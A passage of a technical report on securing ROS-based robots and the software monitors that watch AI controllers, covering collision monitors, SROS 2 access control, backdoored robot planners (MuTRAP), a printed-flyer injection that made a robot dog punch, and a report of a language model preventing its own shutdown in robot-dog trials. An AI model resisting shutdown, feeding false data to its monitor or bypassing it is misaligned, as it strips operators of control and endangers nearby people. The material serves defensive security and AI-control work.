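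In its reply, quoted in Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*, Universal Robots cited the "rigorous safety certification" of its products and said that it monitored potential vulnerabilities. The certification was relevant to faults but not to the researchers' finding, because a certified safety function enforces the limits in its settings and offers little protection once an intruder can change them.

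Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) treats ordinary control and the safety controller separately in its security advisories. Its mobile robots used the default ROS packages, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020). MiR's *PSA-002* concerns default Wi-Fi passwords, and its *PSA-003* concerns default passwords for the web interface. Either flaw could cause the owner to lose control of the robot, but *PSA-002* states that the safety controller's emergency stop function was not affected.

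The default safety-controller password described earlier removed that protection. MiR's *PSA-007* (2021) rates this flaw 9.8 for severity and warns that someone on the robot's internal network could disable the emergency stop function. It adds that the Wi-Fi flaw made the problem especially serious because it could provide access to that network.

In the NVD record, the disabled function is the stop that acts when an object is too close. This is a protective stop, although both the record and the company call it an "emergency stop". Neither specifies whether the red button on the robot would also have failed, so the flaw is stronger evidence about the robot's automatic protection than about the operator's button.

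MiR has given each robot shipped since June 2020 a unique safety-controller password, which it supplies on paper. Owners of older robots have to change the password themselves, and the latest revision of the advisory, from September 2025, still recommends doing so. An older robot may therefore still have the default password, even if its other software is recent.

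## Software safety monitors and the AI controller they watch

A stop button helps only after someone notices the danger. A software safety monitor checks the robot's commands continuously and can act within milliseconds, faster than any operator. But it is an ordinary program and usually depends on the same middleware as the AI controller it watches.

### From a proposed command to an allowed one

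In each cycle, a monitor receives the robot's state, such as its speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, and the controller's proposed command. It applies a rule to these inputs to pass the command unchanged, reduce it or block it, and sends the result towards the motors.

Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, includes such a monitor. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node*, developers define zones around the robot and choose a rule for each. The monitor usually acts when a minimum number of sensor readings, four by default, fall inside a zone.

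| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stop | The robot stops until the obstacle leaves the zone |
| Slow down | The robot keeps a set fraction of its speed, half by default |
| Limit | The robot may not exceed a fixed speed, 0.5 metres per second by default |
| Approach | The robot slows so that any collision is at least a set time away, two seconds by default |

If several rules apply at once, the strictest one takes precedence. Developers can also make a zone larger at higher speeds, since a faster robot needs more room to stop.

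The approach rule limits the robot's speed to *d*/*T*, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle ahead in metres and *T* is the required margin in seconds. With the default margin of two seconds, an obstacle one metre ahead limits the warehouse robot to 0.5 metres per second, and an obstacle half a metre ahead limits it to 0.25. The calculation uses only the robot's own speed. If a person walks towards the robot at one metre per second while it moves at 0.5, a one-metre gap closes in about 0.7 seconds instead of two. A stop zone around the robot would help in that case.

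The monitor normally reads the sensors directly and does not use the navigation software's map of obstacles, so an error in that map does not affect it. Nav2 reports that the monitor takes 4 to 5 milliseconds to process a lidar scan of 360 points, and up to about 20 milliseconds to process 24,000 points from a depth camera or similar sensor. A robot travelling at one metre per second moves two centimetres in 20 milliseconds.

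Old data can cause a much longer delay. By default, the monitor accepts sensor data up to two seconds old and stops the robot if the data is older. The warehouse robot could travel two metres in that time. Nav2's example configuration reduces the limit for the lidar to 0.2 seconds. A developer can also switch the limit off, but then the monitor would not stop the robot if the lidar failed.

Nav2 compares the monitor to a safety-rated scanner connected to a safety controller, but notes that it runs on the robot's general-purpose processor and is not safety-certified. The monitor is meant for people who lack certified hardware or want to use sensors that such hardware does not support.

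### Checking whole tasks

The warehouse robot could obey every speed limit and still swing its arm into a shelf while driving. To prevent this, a monitor has to track tasks as well as speeds.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended an existing monitoring tool to ROS 2 actions, the longer jobs such as driving to a shelf. They tested it in simulation on a mobile base with an arm, much like the warehouse robot. Separate software packages controlled the driving and the arm, and neither had complete knowledge of what the other was doing. The monitor enforced three rules:

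- The robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a compact carrying position.
- It may not start a new arm movement while driving.
- It may not open its gripper while driving.

Without the monitor, the robot moved its arm while driving in one scenario, and in another it dropped a box two metres into a five-metre trip. With the monitor, it kept its arm still, held the box and finished both trips. The team did not test whether the monitor would stop the robot from setting off with its arm extended, so the scenarios show only the second and third rules blocking a request.

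The monitor can reject a task before it starts, but after that it has to send a cancellation request to the program carrying out the task. A frozen or compromised program may not act on that request, whether it comes from the monitor or the operator's tablet. Blocking the program's progress reports would only hide the robot's movement from whoever requested it.

The checks also take time, because the monitor sends each message to a separate program and waits for a verdict. In a benchmark of short calculations, the median run took 6.5 times as long with monitoring. The largest test, with 400 tasks, took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, which adds about 20 milliseconds per task. This delay would hardly matter on a drive lasting several seconds, although a real drive may generate more messages to check. Paltrinieri and Ferrando conclude that the tool needs optimisation before it can handle many short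 or frequent actions. They ran the tasks one at a time, so the benchmark does not measure delays when several tasks run at once.

### The four conditions a monitor needs

A software monitor can protect people only if its inputs are accurate, its process keeps running, nobody else can change its rules, and nothing can override its decisions about what the motors do. The weaknesses described in the earlier sections can break each of these conditions.

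| Condition | Weakness that can break it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful inputs | Sensor spoofing, or false readings on an open topic | The monitor allows a dangerous motion because the path appears clear |
| A process that keeps running | A DDS flaw that crashes a node, or an intruder who stops the program | Nothing checks the commands |
| Rules others cannot change | Control of the main computer, or a default password | The monitor enforces the wrong limits |
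| The last word over the motors | A speed topic that accepts commands from any program | The motors can receive commands that the monitor never checked |

Nav2's limit on the age of sensor data meets only part of the first condition, since recent data can still be false.

The effect of a monitor crash depends on where the monitor sits. Nav2's collision monitor sits between the controller and the motors, so if it crashes, it stops passing commands on. The robot will then stop if its motor controller is designed to halt the motors when commands stop arriving. A monitor that only sends a stop request when it detects danger is riskier, because the robot would keep moving if the monitor crashed. Nav2 also includes a collision detector that reports obstacles without changing the robot's speed. It is useful for sounding an alarm, but a developer who wanted to use it for stopping would have to write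 the code that stops the robot.

The third condition often conflicts with convenience. Operators can switch Nav2's monitor off while the robot is running, which helps when a docked robot has a wall inside its stop zone. Other programs can also supply new zone shapes, for instance after the robot picks up a wide load. On a network without access control, these settings are no better protected than any other message. Developers who don't need zones to change can set fixed ones in the configuration file, which takes priority over shapes that arrive as messages.

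The last condition is easy to break by accident. In *nav2 collision monitor how to recover after stop*, a question on Robotics Stack Exchange, Michael asked how to move a robot away from an obstacle after the monitor had stopped it. The only way Michael had found was to send speed commands directly to the robot, bypassing the monitor. This was a reasonable way to free a stuck robot, but any other program with the same access could have bypassed the monitor too.

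### Why an AI controller is harder to watch

A conventional controller takes its instructions from a few known places, such as an operator's screen or a task list. A controller built on a language model can also take them from text and images, including ones that nobody intended as instructions.

VicOne, which sells security products for cars and robots, demonstrated this with a robot dog at the CyberSec 2026 conference in Taiwan. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports that VicOne's researchers had trained the dog to make a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman, and to take up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When they placed a flyer with large printed text about fighting in front of the woman's picture, the dog made a punching motion instead of the heart.

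The demonstration is weaker evidence than the published experiments on misleading signs described earlier. VicOne trained the model itself, gave it very few behaviours to choose from, and has a commercial interest in the result. iThome describes one performance and gives no success rate. The flyer also covered part of the scene, so a comparison with a blank or neutral flyer would help show how much the words mattered. Even so, the result is consistent with the published experiments. A speed monitor would not necessarily have prevented it, because a robot can punch within its normal speed limits, and only a rule about people nearby would prohibit that motion.

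Messages inside the robot can also mislead a language model. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* points out that a false ROS message might once have affected only one control program. If software now converts that message into text for a language model, the model may treat it as trusted evidence in a much wider chain of reasoning.

An AI controller may also be able to write to the channels that its monitor depends on. On an open network, nothing in ROS 2 stops the warehouse robot's controller from publishing its own lidar distances or allowed speeds. This is mostly a theoretical problem with conventional software, because the programmer decides in advance which topics it publishes to. But a language model with a general tool for publishing messages chooses the topic while the robot is running.

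Even without a harmful goal, the model may misinterpret a topic's name or try another channel after the monitor blocks its first attempt. There is also some evidence that a model may interfere with oversight directly. In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model driving a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. A monitor should therefore not depend on the AI controller's cooperation for any of the four conditions.

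### Permissions in software that connects language models to ROS

Several free tools now connect language models to robots with very little work. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of giving language models access to other software. *ROS MCP Server* works with models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, and requires no changes to the robot's existing code. It lets the model read sensor data, publish on topics, call services and actions, and change settings. *ROS MCP Server Release!* announced support for both ROS 1 and ROS 2. The server connects to the robot through rosbridge, the web add-on whose protections were off by default in the 2018 tests.

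*Amazing ROS 2 MCP* offers similar access without rosbridge. It also includes navigation tools that let a model send the robot to a location, cancel a trip or clear the navigation software's map of obstacles. Clearing the map is a normal way to remove obstacles that are no longer there, but a model could also delete real ones by mistake. That is a good reason for a collision monitor to read the sensors directly instead of relying on the map.

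These permissions are convenient for exploring a robot in a laboratory, but they are far broader than most tasks require. A model that fetches boxes does not need to publish lidar readings or change the safety monitor's settings. An outdated copy of the *ROS MCP Server* description in an online directory lists permission controls as a planned feature. They may have been added since, as has support for actions, which the copy also lists as planned.

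*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) takes a more restrictive approach, placing software between a language model and ROS 2 to check every command the model proposes. On a small wheeled robot, the model could read certain sensors, request a speed and send the robot to a destination. The software blocked service calls, changes to settings and speeds above one metre per second. When it blocked a command, it recorded the attempt and returned the reason to the model so that the model could try something else. A separate emergency-stop command worked without the model.

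The team tested four models with prompts designed to push them past these limits, such as requests to go as fast as possible or ignore the safety rules. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to at least one blocked command.

| Model | Wheeled TurtleBot3 | Four-legged Go2 | Humanoid G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% |
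| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% |

Each model received 100 prompts on the wheeled robot and 50 on each of the other robots. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude on the wheeled robot could easily be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be. These versions date from early 2026, so the exact ranking matters less than the finding that switching models may change how much work the monitor has to do.

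Cardenas and colleagues report that their software intercepted every command outside the policy, but they identified those commands by looking for ones the software had blocked. This method would have missed any dangerous command that the software wrongly allowed. The result does show that none of the recognised violations reached the robot. A separate check of the robot's movements against the policy would be better evidence that no violations got through.

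The team also used GPT-5.2 to compare ROSClaw with ROSA, a similar tool from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, while enforcing the same limits in both. Telling the model the limits reduced the share of prompts with a blocked command from 22% to 14% in ROSA, and from 12% to 9% in ROSClaw. This takes almost no effort, but it can't replace enforcement because the model still attempted some blocked commands.

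Some failures on ordinary tasks came from using the wrong channel. In 41% of Llama 4's failed trials on the humanoid, the model published on a topic when it should have requested an action. About a fifth of failures across all models involved repeating a blocked command unchanged. ROSClaw did not yet have a way to break such loops, though the team planned to add one. A monitor therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, even when the model is only confused.

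ROSClaw checks only the commands that pass through it. If the computer running the language model can reach the robot's network in other ways, ROS 2 needs its own access control to enforce the same restrictions. The main check covers only speed and the list of permitted channels. An optional lidar check blocks forward motion when an obstacle is within 35 centimetres, but ROSClaw leaves general collision avoidance to other software. The models averaged 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per step, in which time a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 1.3 to 2.3 metres. A language model this slow can choose a destination, but a faster system has to detect people in the robot's path.

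### Checking a plan before the robot carries it out

Many robots use a language model to turn a request into a list of steps, which other software then carries out. A monitor can therefore check the whole list before the robot moves.

Some monitors do this with fixed rules. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which extracts safety-related facts from a request and applies a deterministic rule to them. If SafeGate accepts the request, it sets conditions that must stay true during the task and conditions that should end it. Its developers tested it on 230 benchmark tasks, 30 simulated scenarios and real robots, and found that it accepted far fewer defective commands while still allowing most harmless ones. *LabGuard* (2026) turns a laboratory's written safety rules into monitors, such as one that blocks a robot from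 mixing two chemicals that react dangerously.

Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but someone has to think of each danger in advance. Another language model can judge the plan instead. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes systems that divide the work among a planner, a safety planner and a judge. A judge can detect dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may share the planner's weaknesses.

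An owner who tested a robot only on ordinary requests would probably not notice that its planner had been tampered with. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a Binghamton University paper accepted for a major robotics conference in 2026, shows that someone helping to adapt a language model to a robot could hide triggers that later made it produce harmful plans. They would need to supply the training data or have access to the training process, but would not need access to the robot or the main model. Across seven models, the triggers worked 97% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the models avoided harmful plans at least 99% of the time and completed simulated household tasks about as often as unaltered ones.

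*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence that checks the plan itself, wherever the harmful steps came from. PROTEA first limits its description of the surroundings to objects relevant to the plan. It then asks a language model to judge whether each step is safe, given the earlier steps and the current state of each object. If the step seems safe, PROTEA uses the model again to update the objects' states. Tracking these states can reveal harm that is not apparent from any single step, such as when a robot puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away.

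To test PROTEA, the team wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into 750 harmless household plans. In the harder cases, they spread the harmful steps among ordinary ones. They compared PROTEA with a model asked to judge the whole plan at once, measuring precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of harmful plans caught).

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
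|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.807 | 0.940 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.754 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.689 | 0.955 | 0.946 |

PROTEA made the results worse overall for these three models because it caught about the same share of harmful plans but raised many more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were false rose from 7% to 31%. The models began flagging harmless steps, such as walking towards a bin, when these were viewed in isolation, and sometimes treated waste as harm.

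PROTEA helped three other models more. When judging whole plans, Llama 3.3 caught 79% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 53% and Phi-4 51%. PROTEA substantially improved all three, even on the hardest plans. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method based on the model. All six models are now old, and a current model might need less help or make different mistakes.

The results do not establish how well PROTEA would protect a robot with a compromised planner. The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves instead of collecting plans from the altered models in the *MuTRAP* study. They also assumed that the judge was trustworthy and had an accurate description of the room, so the defence again depends on truthful inputs. In their demonstration, a real robot arm carried out a harmful plan by throwing away a container of medicine. This confirms that such plans are physically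 dangerous, but it did not test whether the defence could stop one.

Plan checks also have a limit that better models would not remove. Feng and colleagues point out that checks on text do not verify whether an action is physically safe for a given robot in a given place. "Carry the box to the loading bay" is a harmless instruction, but someone may step into the aisle after the judge approves it. They recommend checking proposed actions against physical limits and adding safeguards that work while the robot moves.

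### Enforcing limits at the motor interface

Every command has to reach the motors, whichever program sent it and whichever topic it used. A monitor that enforced limits at that point could override the AI controller, even if the controller could publish on every topic. It would also need less information than a collision monitor, because checking speed or force does not require understanding the task.

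Some research systems already check commands close to the motors. The Raven II surgical robot, for example, stops if a motor command is unsafe. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes another approach, a filter that changes the final control command as little as possible to keep the robot within safe bounds. The survey presents this as a last layer of protection for when the plan is wrong. The filter still needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state.

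Proposals for a version that would work on many robots are at a much earlier stage. *Proposal*, a thread on the ROS forum, describes a small device that would sit in front of the motors and limit speed, acceleration and force. A machine-readable "safety contract" would state the limits, and a set of tests would check whether the device enforced them. The developer who started the thread had published a draft of the contract and a sample of the test records, but was still working on a prototype and asking where in the system the limits belonged. The developer aimed to give people a repeatable way to check a claim that such limits work, without promising that the robot would be safe.

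The only person who replied with detailed advice recommended testing whether commands can reach the motors by a route that the device does not cover. In that person's experience, most real failures come from such a route rather than from a weakness in the one that is covered. The other recommended tests were what happens when the checking program stops running and whether the limits still hold when commands arrive quickly. A device that enforces a limit at 10 commands per second but not at 200 would offer much less protection than its specification suggests.

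A second proposal has drawn more scepticism. *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?* presents software that would allow or block each motor command and record it, and would keep permission to move separate from permission to install programs. One forum member replied that the website and code did not make clear what the software did. The thread on Open Robotics Discourse has seven replies, the latest from 22 September 2026. The software is public, but neither proposal has yet had robot trials like those Cardenas and colleagues ran for ROSClaw.

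Like a safety controller, a separate device at the motors protects against an intruder on the main computer only if nobody can change the device's limits from that computer. Every motor command also has to pass through the device, and it needs a defined response to lost power, damaged messages and its own failure.

Even a perfect speed limit would leave some dangers in place. Suppose the device holds the warehouse robot to 0.5 metres per second. With the same brakes as in the earlier stopping example, the robot stops about 6 centimetres after they engage, compared with 25 centimetres at one metre per second. The lower speed also gives every other safeguard more time to work. But the device cannot detect what is in the aisle, so it would let the robot drive into a person at half a metre per second unless a sensor or an operator triggered a stop.

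## Authentication and access control in ROS 2

ROS 2 can reject messages from programs without valid credentials and limit what programs with credentials may send. On the warehouse robot, this could prevent a stranger's laptop, or the AI controller itself, from sending the motors a speed command that the safety monitor hasn't checked.

DDS Security, part of the DDS standard, defines these protections, and developers set them up with the SROS 2 tools. The source of a security problem determines how many robots it can affect. A flaw in the standard can affect every vendor's DDS implementation, a flaw in the tools affects everyone who uses them, and a configuration mistake affects only the robots that share that configuration.

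### From a certificate to an encrypted message

The robot's owner first creates a certificate authority, which in ROS 2 is a pair of digital keys rather than an organisation. The owner signs files with the private key, and every node checks the signatures with the public key.

The owner then divides the nodes into enclaves. The nodes in an enclave share one identity and one set of permissions. In the ROS 2 design, an enclave can be as small as one process or as large as a swarm of robots. Each enclave has its own private key and a certificate, a signed file linking the enclave's name to its public key.

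When two participants discover each other, they exchange certificates and check the authority's signature (Mayoral-Vilches, White et al., 2022, *SROS2*). Since anyone could copy a certificate, each participant must also prove that it holds the matching private key by answering a challenge.

Two more signed files set the security rules. The governance file applies to the whole network and determines, for example, whether participants without credentials may join. The permissions file applies to one enclave and lists the topics its nodes may publish or subscribe to. Once two participants have accepted each other's credentials, they agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt their messages and detect any that were altered in transit.

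The signatures stop a node from changing its own permissions. The official ROS 2 tutorial *Understanding the security keystore* has the reader add a single space or blank line to a permissions file. The signature then no longer matches, and under strict checking the node fails to start. A second node with an intact file starts normally.

The authority's private key needs the most protection, because anyone who has it can admit new participants and rewrite permissions. The robot does not need this key to run, so the owner can store it offline. An intruder on the robot's main computer could then use the existing credentials but could not sign new permissions.

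### What is off by default

ROS 2 leaves all of this switched off, and some of the defaults remain weak after a developer switches it on.

| Feature | Default | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Security as a whole | Off | Any program on the network can join |
| Strict checking | Off | A node with missing or faulty security files starts without protection |
| Encryption of the outer layer of messages | Off, though the layer is signed | An eavesdropper can learn which participants communicate |
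| Separate authorities for identity and permissions | Off | One stolen key compromises both |
| Security logging | Unused | The robot may have no record of refused connections |

Fazzari (2019) explains in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* that ROS 2 uses only the three DDS Security features that every compliant product must support: authentication, access control and encryption. ROS 2 leaves out logging because DDS Security makes it optional for vendors.

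The lack of strict checking could easily mislead an owner. If an update deletes the safety monitor's security files, the monitor will still start, but without security, according to the ROS 2 documentation. The other nodes won't communicate with it, so it will run without receiving lidar readings. If the update deletes every node's security files, the robot will work normally but have no protection. With strict checking, both cases cause an obvious failure at startup.

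DDS supports separate authorities for identity and permissions, but the SROS 2 tools create only one for both. Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, cite an earlier finding that this default can let a node approve its own permissions. They do not mention a fix.

Support for these features varies with the ROS 2 release and the middleware, according to ROS 2's *Setting up security*. A developer who changes the middleware therefore has to check that the protections still work.

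### A policy for the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot needs a policy under which the AI controller can only propose motion. The following rules would achieve that, if the robot denies everything they do not list.

| Program | May send | May receive |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Distance readings | Nothing |
| AI controller | Proposed motion | Distance readings, the task |
| Safety monitor | Allowed motion, stop request | Distance readings, proposed motion |
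| Operator's tablet | The task, stop request, permission to restart | The robot's status |
| Motor controller | The robot's status | Allowed motion, stop request, permission to restart |

The tablet and the monitor can both stop the robot, but only the tablet can restart it. This restriction requires separate topics for stopping and restarting, because SROS 2 controls which programs may publish on a topic but doesn't limit the content of their messages. If "stop" and "restart" were two values of the same message on a single topic, every program that could stop the robot could also restart it.

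The AI controller and the safety monitor must also run in separate processes because, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out, all nodes in one process share an enclave. If a developer combined the two programs to save memory, the AI controller would gain the monitor's permission to send final motion commands. The policy also has to cover services, or the AI controller might be able to change the monitor's settings.

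These rules prevent a visitor's laptop from joining the system. They also prevent the AI controller from publishing its own lidar readings, approving its own speed, restarting the robot after a stop or reporting that the robot is stationary. They apply whether an attempt is deliberate or accidental, as when a language model picks the wrong topic by mistake.

The access control policy does not make a proposed motion safe or protect against a bad rule in the monitor. Shen and colleagues found that authenticated data can still be false. Someone who steals the tablet could restart the robot, and a crash or a flooded network could still keep a stop request from arriving.

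If a language model and the operator's web page both reach a ROS 2 robot through the same bridge program, SROS 2 applies the bridge's permissions to both, so the model could restart the robot if the operator can. Giving the model and the web page separate bridges, each in its own enclave, would avoid this.

Real policies are much longer than this one, so developers seldom write them from scratch. To create one for a TurtleBot3 running Nav2, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the robot, had SROS 2 record which nodes used which topics, and turned the recording into a policy. They then restarted the robot with the policy enforced, looked for refused messages, and corrected the permissions until everything worked.

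The recording captures a single moment, so it can easily miss brief events such as service and action requests. This is a problem for oversight because people rarely stop or cancel anything during a normal run. A policy based on the recording could block the request to cancel an arm movement, and nobody would find out until they needed it. Developers should therefore test every way of stopping the robot after they switch security on.

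A recording may also include access that a program uses but doesn't need. *Automating ROS2 Security Policies Extraction through Static Analysis*, by Zanatta, Caiazza and colleagues, proposes working out permissions from the source code instead. This could find a rarely used stop request without anyone triggering it, but a person would still have to decide whether each program should have the access its code uses.

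### Delay, processor load and adoption

Developers often worry that encryption will slow a robot down. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, measured the effect in 2022 on TurtleBot3 robots with a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer. One robot sent another messages of 8 to 4,096 bytes over a local network, 10 to 100 times a second. Each test lasted 60 seconds, and the team averaged the results of ten repetitions.

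The team also measured processor load during two ordinary tasks. Without security, navigation used 42.5% of the processor and exploration used 45.2%. Enabling SROS 2 did not significantly increase either figure. The study presents SROS 2's delay in charts but gives no number.

There are more exact figures for a stronger scheme the team designed, which encrypts each message so only its intended recipients can read it.

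| Task | Processor load, no security | Processor load, stronger scheme | Memory, no security | Memory, stronger scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 42.5% | 62.9% | 280 MB | 354 MB |
| Exploration | 45.2% | 72.3% | 327 MB | 396 MB |

The scheme added about 4 milliseconds to each message, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of nodes in a chain. On the warehouse robot, a lidar reading leads to a motor command in three messages, so the total delay would be about 12 milliseconds. At one metre per second, the robot would travel an extra 1.2 centimetres before responding. That delay is acceptable for a wheeled robot, though perhaps not for a legged robot keeping its balance. The team wrote the scheme in Python and expected a faster language to reduce the load.

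These tests cover commands and small sensor readings, but not video. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is about 920,000 bytes, 225 times the size of the largest message in the tests. A robot whose learned controller uses several cameras could have much higher overhead.

Sakib and colleagues cite studies in which developers switched the protections off because of delay and reduced throughput. They also blame the complexity of the configuration. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that complexity may be the bigger obstacle for a robot that sends mostly small messages, since the protections hardly changed the load even on a very modest computer.

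The number of robots that use SROS 2 is unknown. The nearest figures come from a survey of the ROS community cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in which 73% of participants thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots and only 26% had invested. The survey covered security in general, and people who answer a security survey may care about the subject more than most. Mayoral-Vilches, the lead author of both the survey and the SROS 2 paper that cites it, co-founded Alias Robotics, the security company that funded the paper. Still, at least one commercial robot, the Vision 60, shipped with ROS 2 authentication off.

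### Four flaws found by model checking

Deng and colleagues also looked for flaws in SROS 2 itself using model checking, in which a computer searches a simplified description of a system for any state that breaks a stated rule. One rule was that a node's actual access must always match what the owner has granted. The team assumed that the owner had configured everything correctly but that an attacker controlled one robot in the fleet, so all four flaws they found require an insider.

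| Flaw | Source of the fault | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions that the owner has replaced can remain usable | ROS 2's design, which lacks automatic revocation | A robot keeps access it should have lost | Manual revocation documented by 2022, no automatic fix then |
| New permissions take effect only when a node restarts | ROS 2's design | A running node keeps its old access | No fix reported in 2022 |
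| Default settings reveal which nodes use which topics | SROS 2's defaults | An insider can infer what other robots are doing | Proposed change still marked open |
| Permissions files describe other nodes' access | Official examples and the projects that copy them | An insider learns how the system is protected | Owners can write narrower files |

The flaws affected all three ROS 2 releases the team examined, and the ROS 2 developers acknowledged them. In a physical test with three TurtleBots in a model of an Amazon warehouse, a robot that had kept its old access sent false positions for a second robot, which then drove into walls and other robots. When the researchers switched on the second robot's own obstacle avoidance, it stopped instead, because its sensor readings contradicted its instructions. This safeguard worked even though access control had failed, because it did not depend on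 the fleet's messages.

Model checking, as the team used it, can prove that a flaw exists but can't rule out others. The researchers found another flaw manually. The size and timing of messages can reveal which nodes are communicating, even with encryption on.

The first two flaws matter most for oversight. A running AI controller keeps its old access until it restarts, so an owner who reduces a misbehaving controller's permissions may wrongly assume that the change has taken effect. A compromised controller might not restart when commanded to.

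Version 1.2 of the DDS Security standard, published in 2024, goes some way towards solving this problem. OMG, the industry body responsible for the standard, says it supports changing keys when the owner revokes a certificate, when a certificate expires or when access rights change. The DDS vendor RTI enables these key changes by default. Version 7.6.0 of its product also enforces the expiry of permissions and lets an owner extend them while the system is running, according to RTI's *Previous Releases*.

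These improvements do not show that ROS 2 is fixed. RTI's notes cover only its own product, not Fast DDS, the ROS 2 default. The standard is also unfinished. OMG's *DDS-SECURITY 1.3b1 RTF Avatar*, a list of work for the next version, still includes an open item on certificates and permissions that can change during operation. Version 1.2 also introduced a minor problem by accidentally making two new settings compulsory, so older governance files fail a formal check. OMG's *DDS Security Avatar* listed that mistake as open in December 2025.

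Version 1.2 also addresses the flooding problem from the 2021 DDS study. Its solution is a secret that all participants share in advance, which can protect even the first messages between them (OMG, 2021). An outsider without the secret could no longer provoke the replies if the robot's DDS product supports the feature and the owner switches it on.

Progress on the leak of node information has been slower. In *Set rtps_protection_kind to ENCRYPT by default*, vmayoral (2019) proposed encrypting the outer layer of messages, and the project page marks the proposal as open. Accepting it might not stop the leak, because vmayoral reported in a second GitHub issue the same day that the information leaks whatever the setting.

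### Programs from different developers on one robot

A robot often runs software that its owner did not write. In 2025, Xia, Gao and Shi reported in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers. They asked whether SROS 2 could protect the robot's other programs if one of these packages was malicious.

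Researchers found that SROS 2 often could not restrict programs to their assigned permissions. An enclave is only loosely tied to its program, so a malicious program that obtains another enclave's credentials can use that enclave's permissions. New nodes that a program creates also do not necessarily inherit its restrictions. In a simulated office with SROS 2 enabled, a cleaning robot that was supposed to stay in public areas gained control of the doors to private rooms.

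This weakness is in ROS 2's design, and it matters for an AI controller that can write and run code. The warehouse robot's policy depends on the AI controller having no access to the safety monitor's private key. SROS 2 does not guarantee this if both programs run under the same user account. Separate accounts with strict file permissions would help, and separate computers would help more.

A second weakness is that topics remain anonymous under SROS 2, so a receiver cannot check which of several permitted publishers sent a message. In a simulation of the Autoware driving system, a program with legitimate access to a shared position topic could make the vehicle misjudge its location. On the warehouse robot, the motor controller could not distinguish a stop sent by the tablet from one sent by the monitor, but this does no harm because it should obey both. For final motion commands, the best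 solution is to permit only one publisher, as the policy does.

The researchers also tested a bridge that connects ROS 2 to older ROS 1 programs. ROS 1 has no security, so the bridge exposed otherwise protected ROS 2 topics. In their camera example, an unauthorised program could read and alter images and shut down the operator's display. This is partly a deployment fault, because an owner can remove the bridge, but many owners install one because they still depend on ROS 1.

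The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the report and discussed it at a project meeting, but Xia and colleagues report no fixes. They recommend tying each enclave to a specific program and letting receivers authenticate individual messages. Meanwhile, they built a tool that inspects packages for topics whose names might collide. It found 92.6% of the 539 topics that the researchers had identified by hand, with a false positive rate of about 3%.

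### Stolen keys

Sakib and colleagues showed that a compromised software package could leak a robot's keys while the owner was setting up SROS 2. The attacker could then use these valid credentials to join the protected network as a legitimate participant.

The team tested the consequences on a QCar2 research vehicle running ROS 2 Humble. False messages made the vehicle brake without cause, speed up until it crashed, turn off course and miss a stop sign. The researchers ran each test separately and gave no success rates, so the study shows that these effects are possible but not how reliably an attacker could cause them.

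The attack relied on a tampered copy of the SROS 2 tools that the owner had installed, not on a flaw in the DDS standard or the genuine tools. SROS 2 then accepted the stolen credentials as designed. No update to ROS 2 can fully prevent this. An owner who discovers such a theft has to revoke the stolen keys and create new ones. Xia and colleagues point out that this means updating the security files on every device and restarting the nodes, unless the owner waits for the old credentials to expire.

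The same experiment contains some of the best evidence that SROS 2 works. Before the theft, a second vehicle on the same network could not see any of the protected topics.

### Controlling where information goes next

SROS 2 controls which programs may receive a message, but not what they do with it. Suppose the warehouse robot has a program that shrinks camera images. It is allowed to read the images, but it could then publish them on a topic that anyone may read. Xia and colleagues found a similar leak in Autoware, where detailed fault data from a restricted topic also appeared on a public one.

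Information-flow control attaches restrictions to data so that they still apply after a program has processed it. In *Decentralized Information-Flow Control for ROS2*, Pandya, Kumar and colleagues built a version called Picaros that works on top of SROS 2. For example, a camera adds a label to its images, and any data that another program derives from them inherits the label. A program can decrypt the labelled data only if the camera has given it permission.

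In one example, a robot's images go to a logging program for storage. The images carry a label that stops the logger from reading them, because they could identify people. The camera authorises one other program to remove the label after blurring people's faces, so the logger can read the blurred images but not the originals. Without a trusted program like this, labels would accumulate until hardly anyone could use the data.

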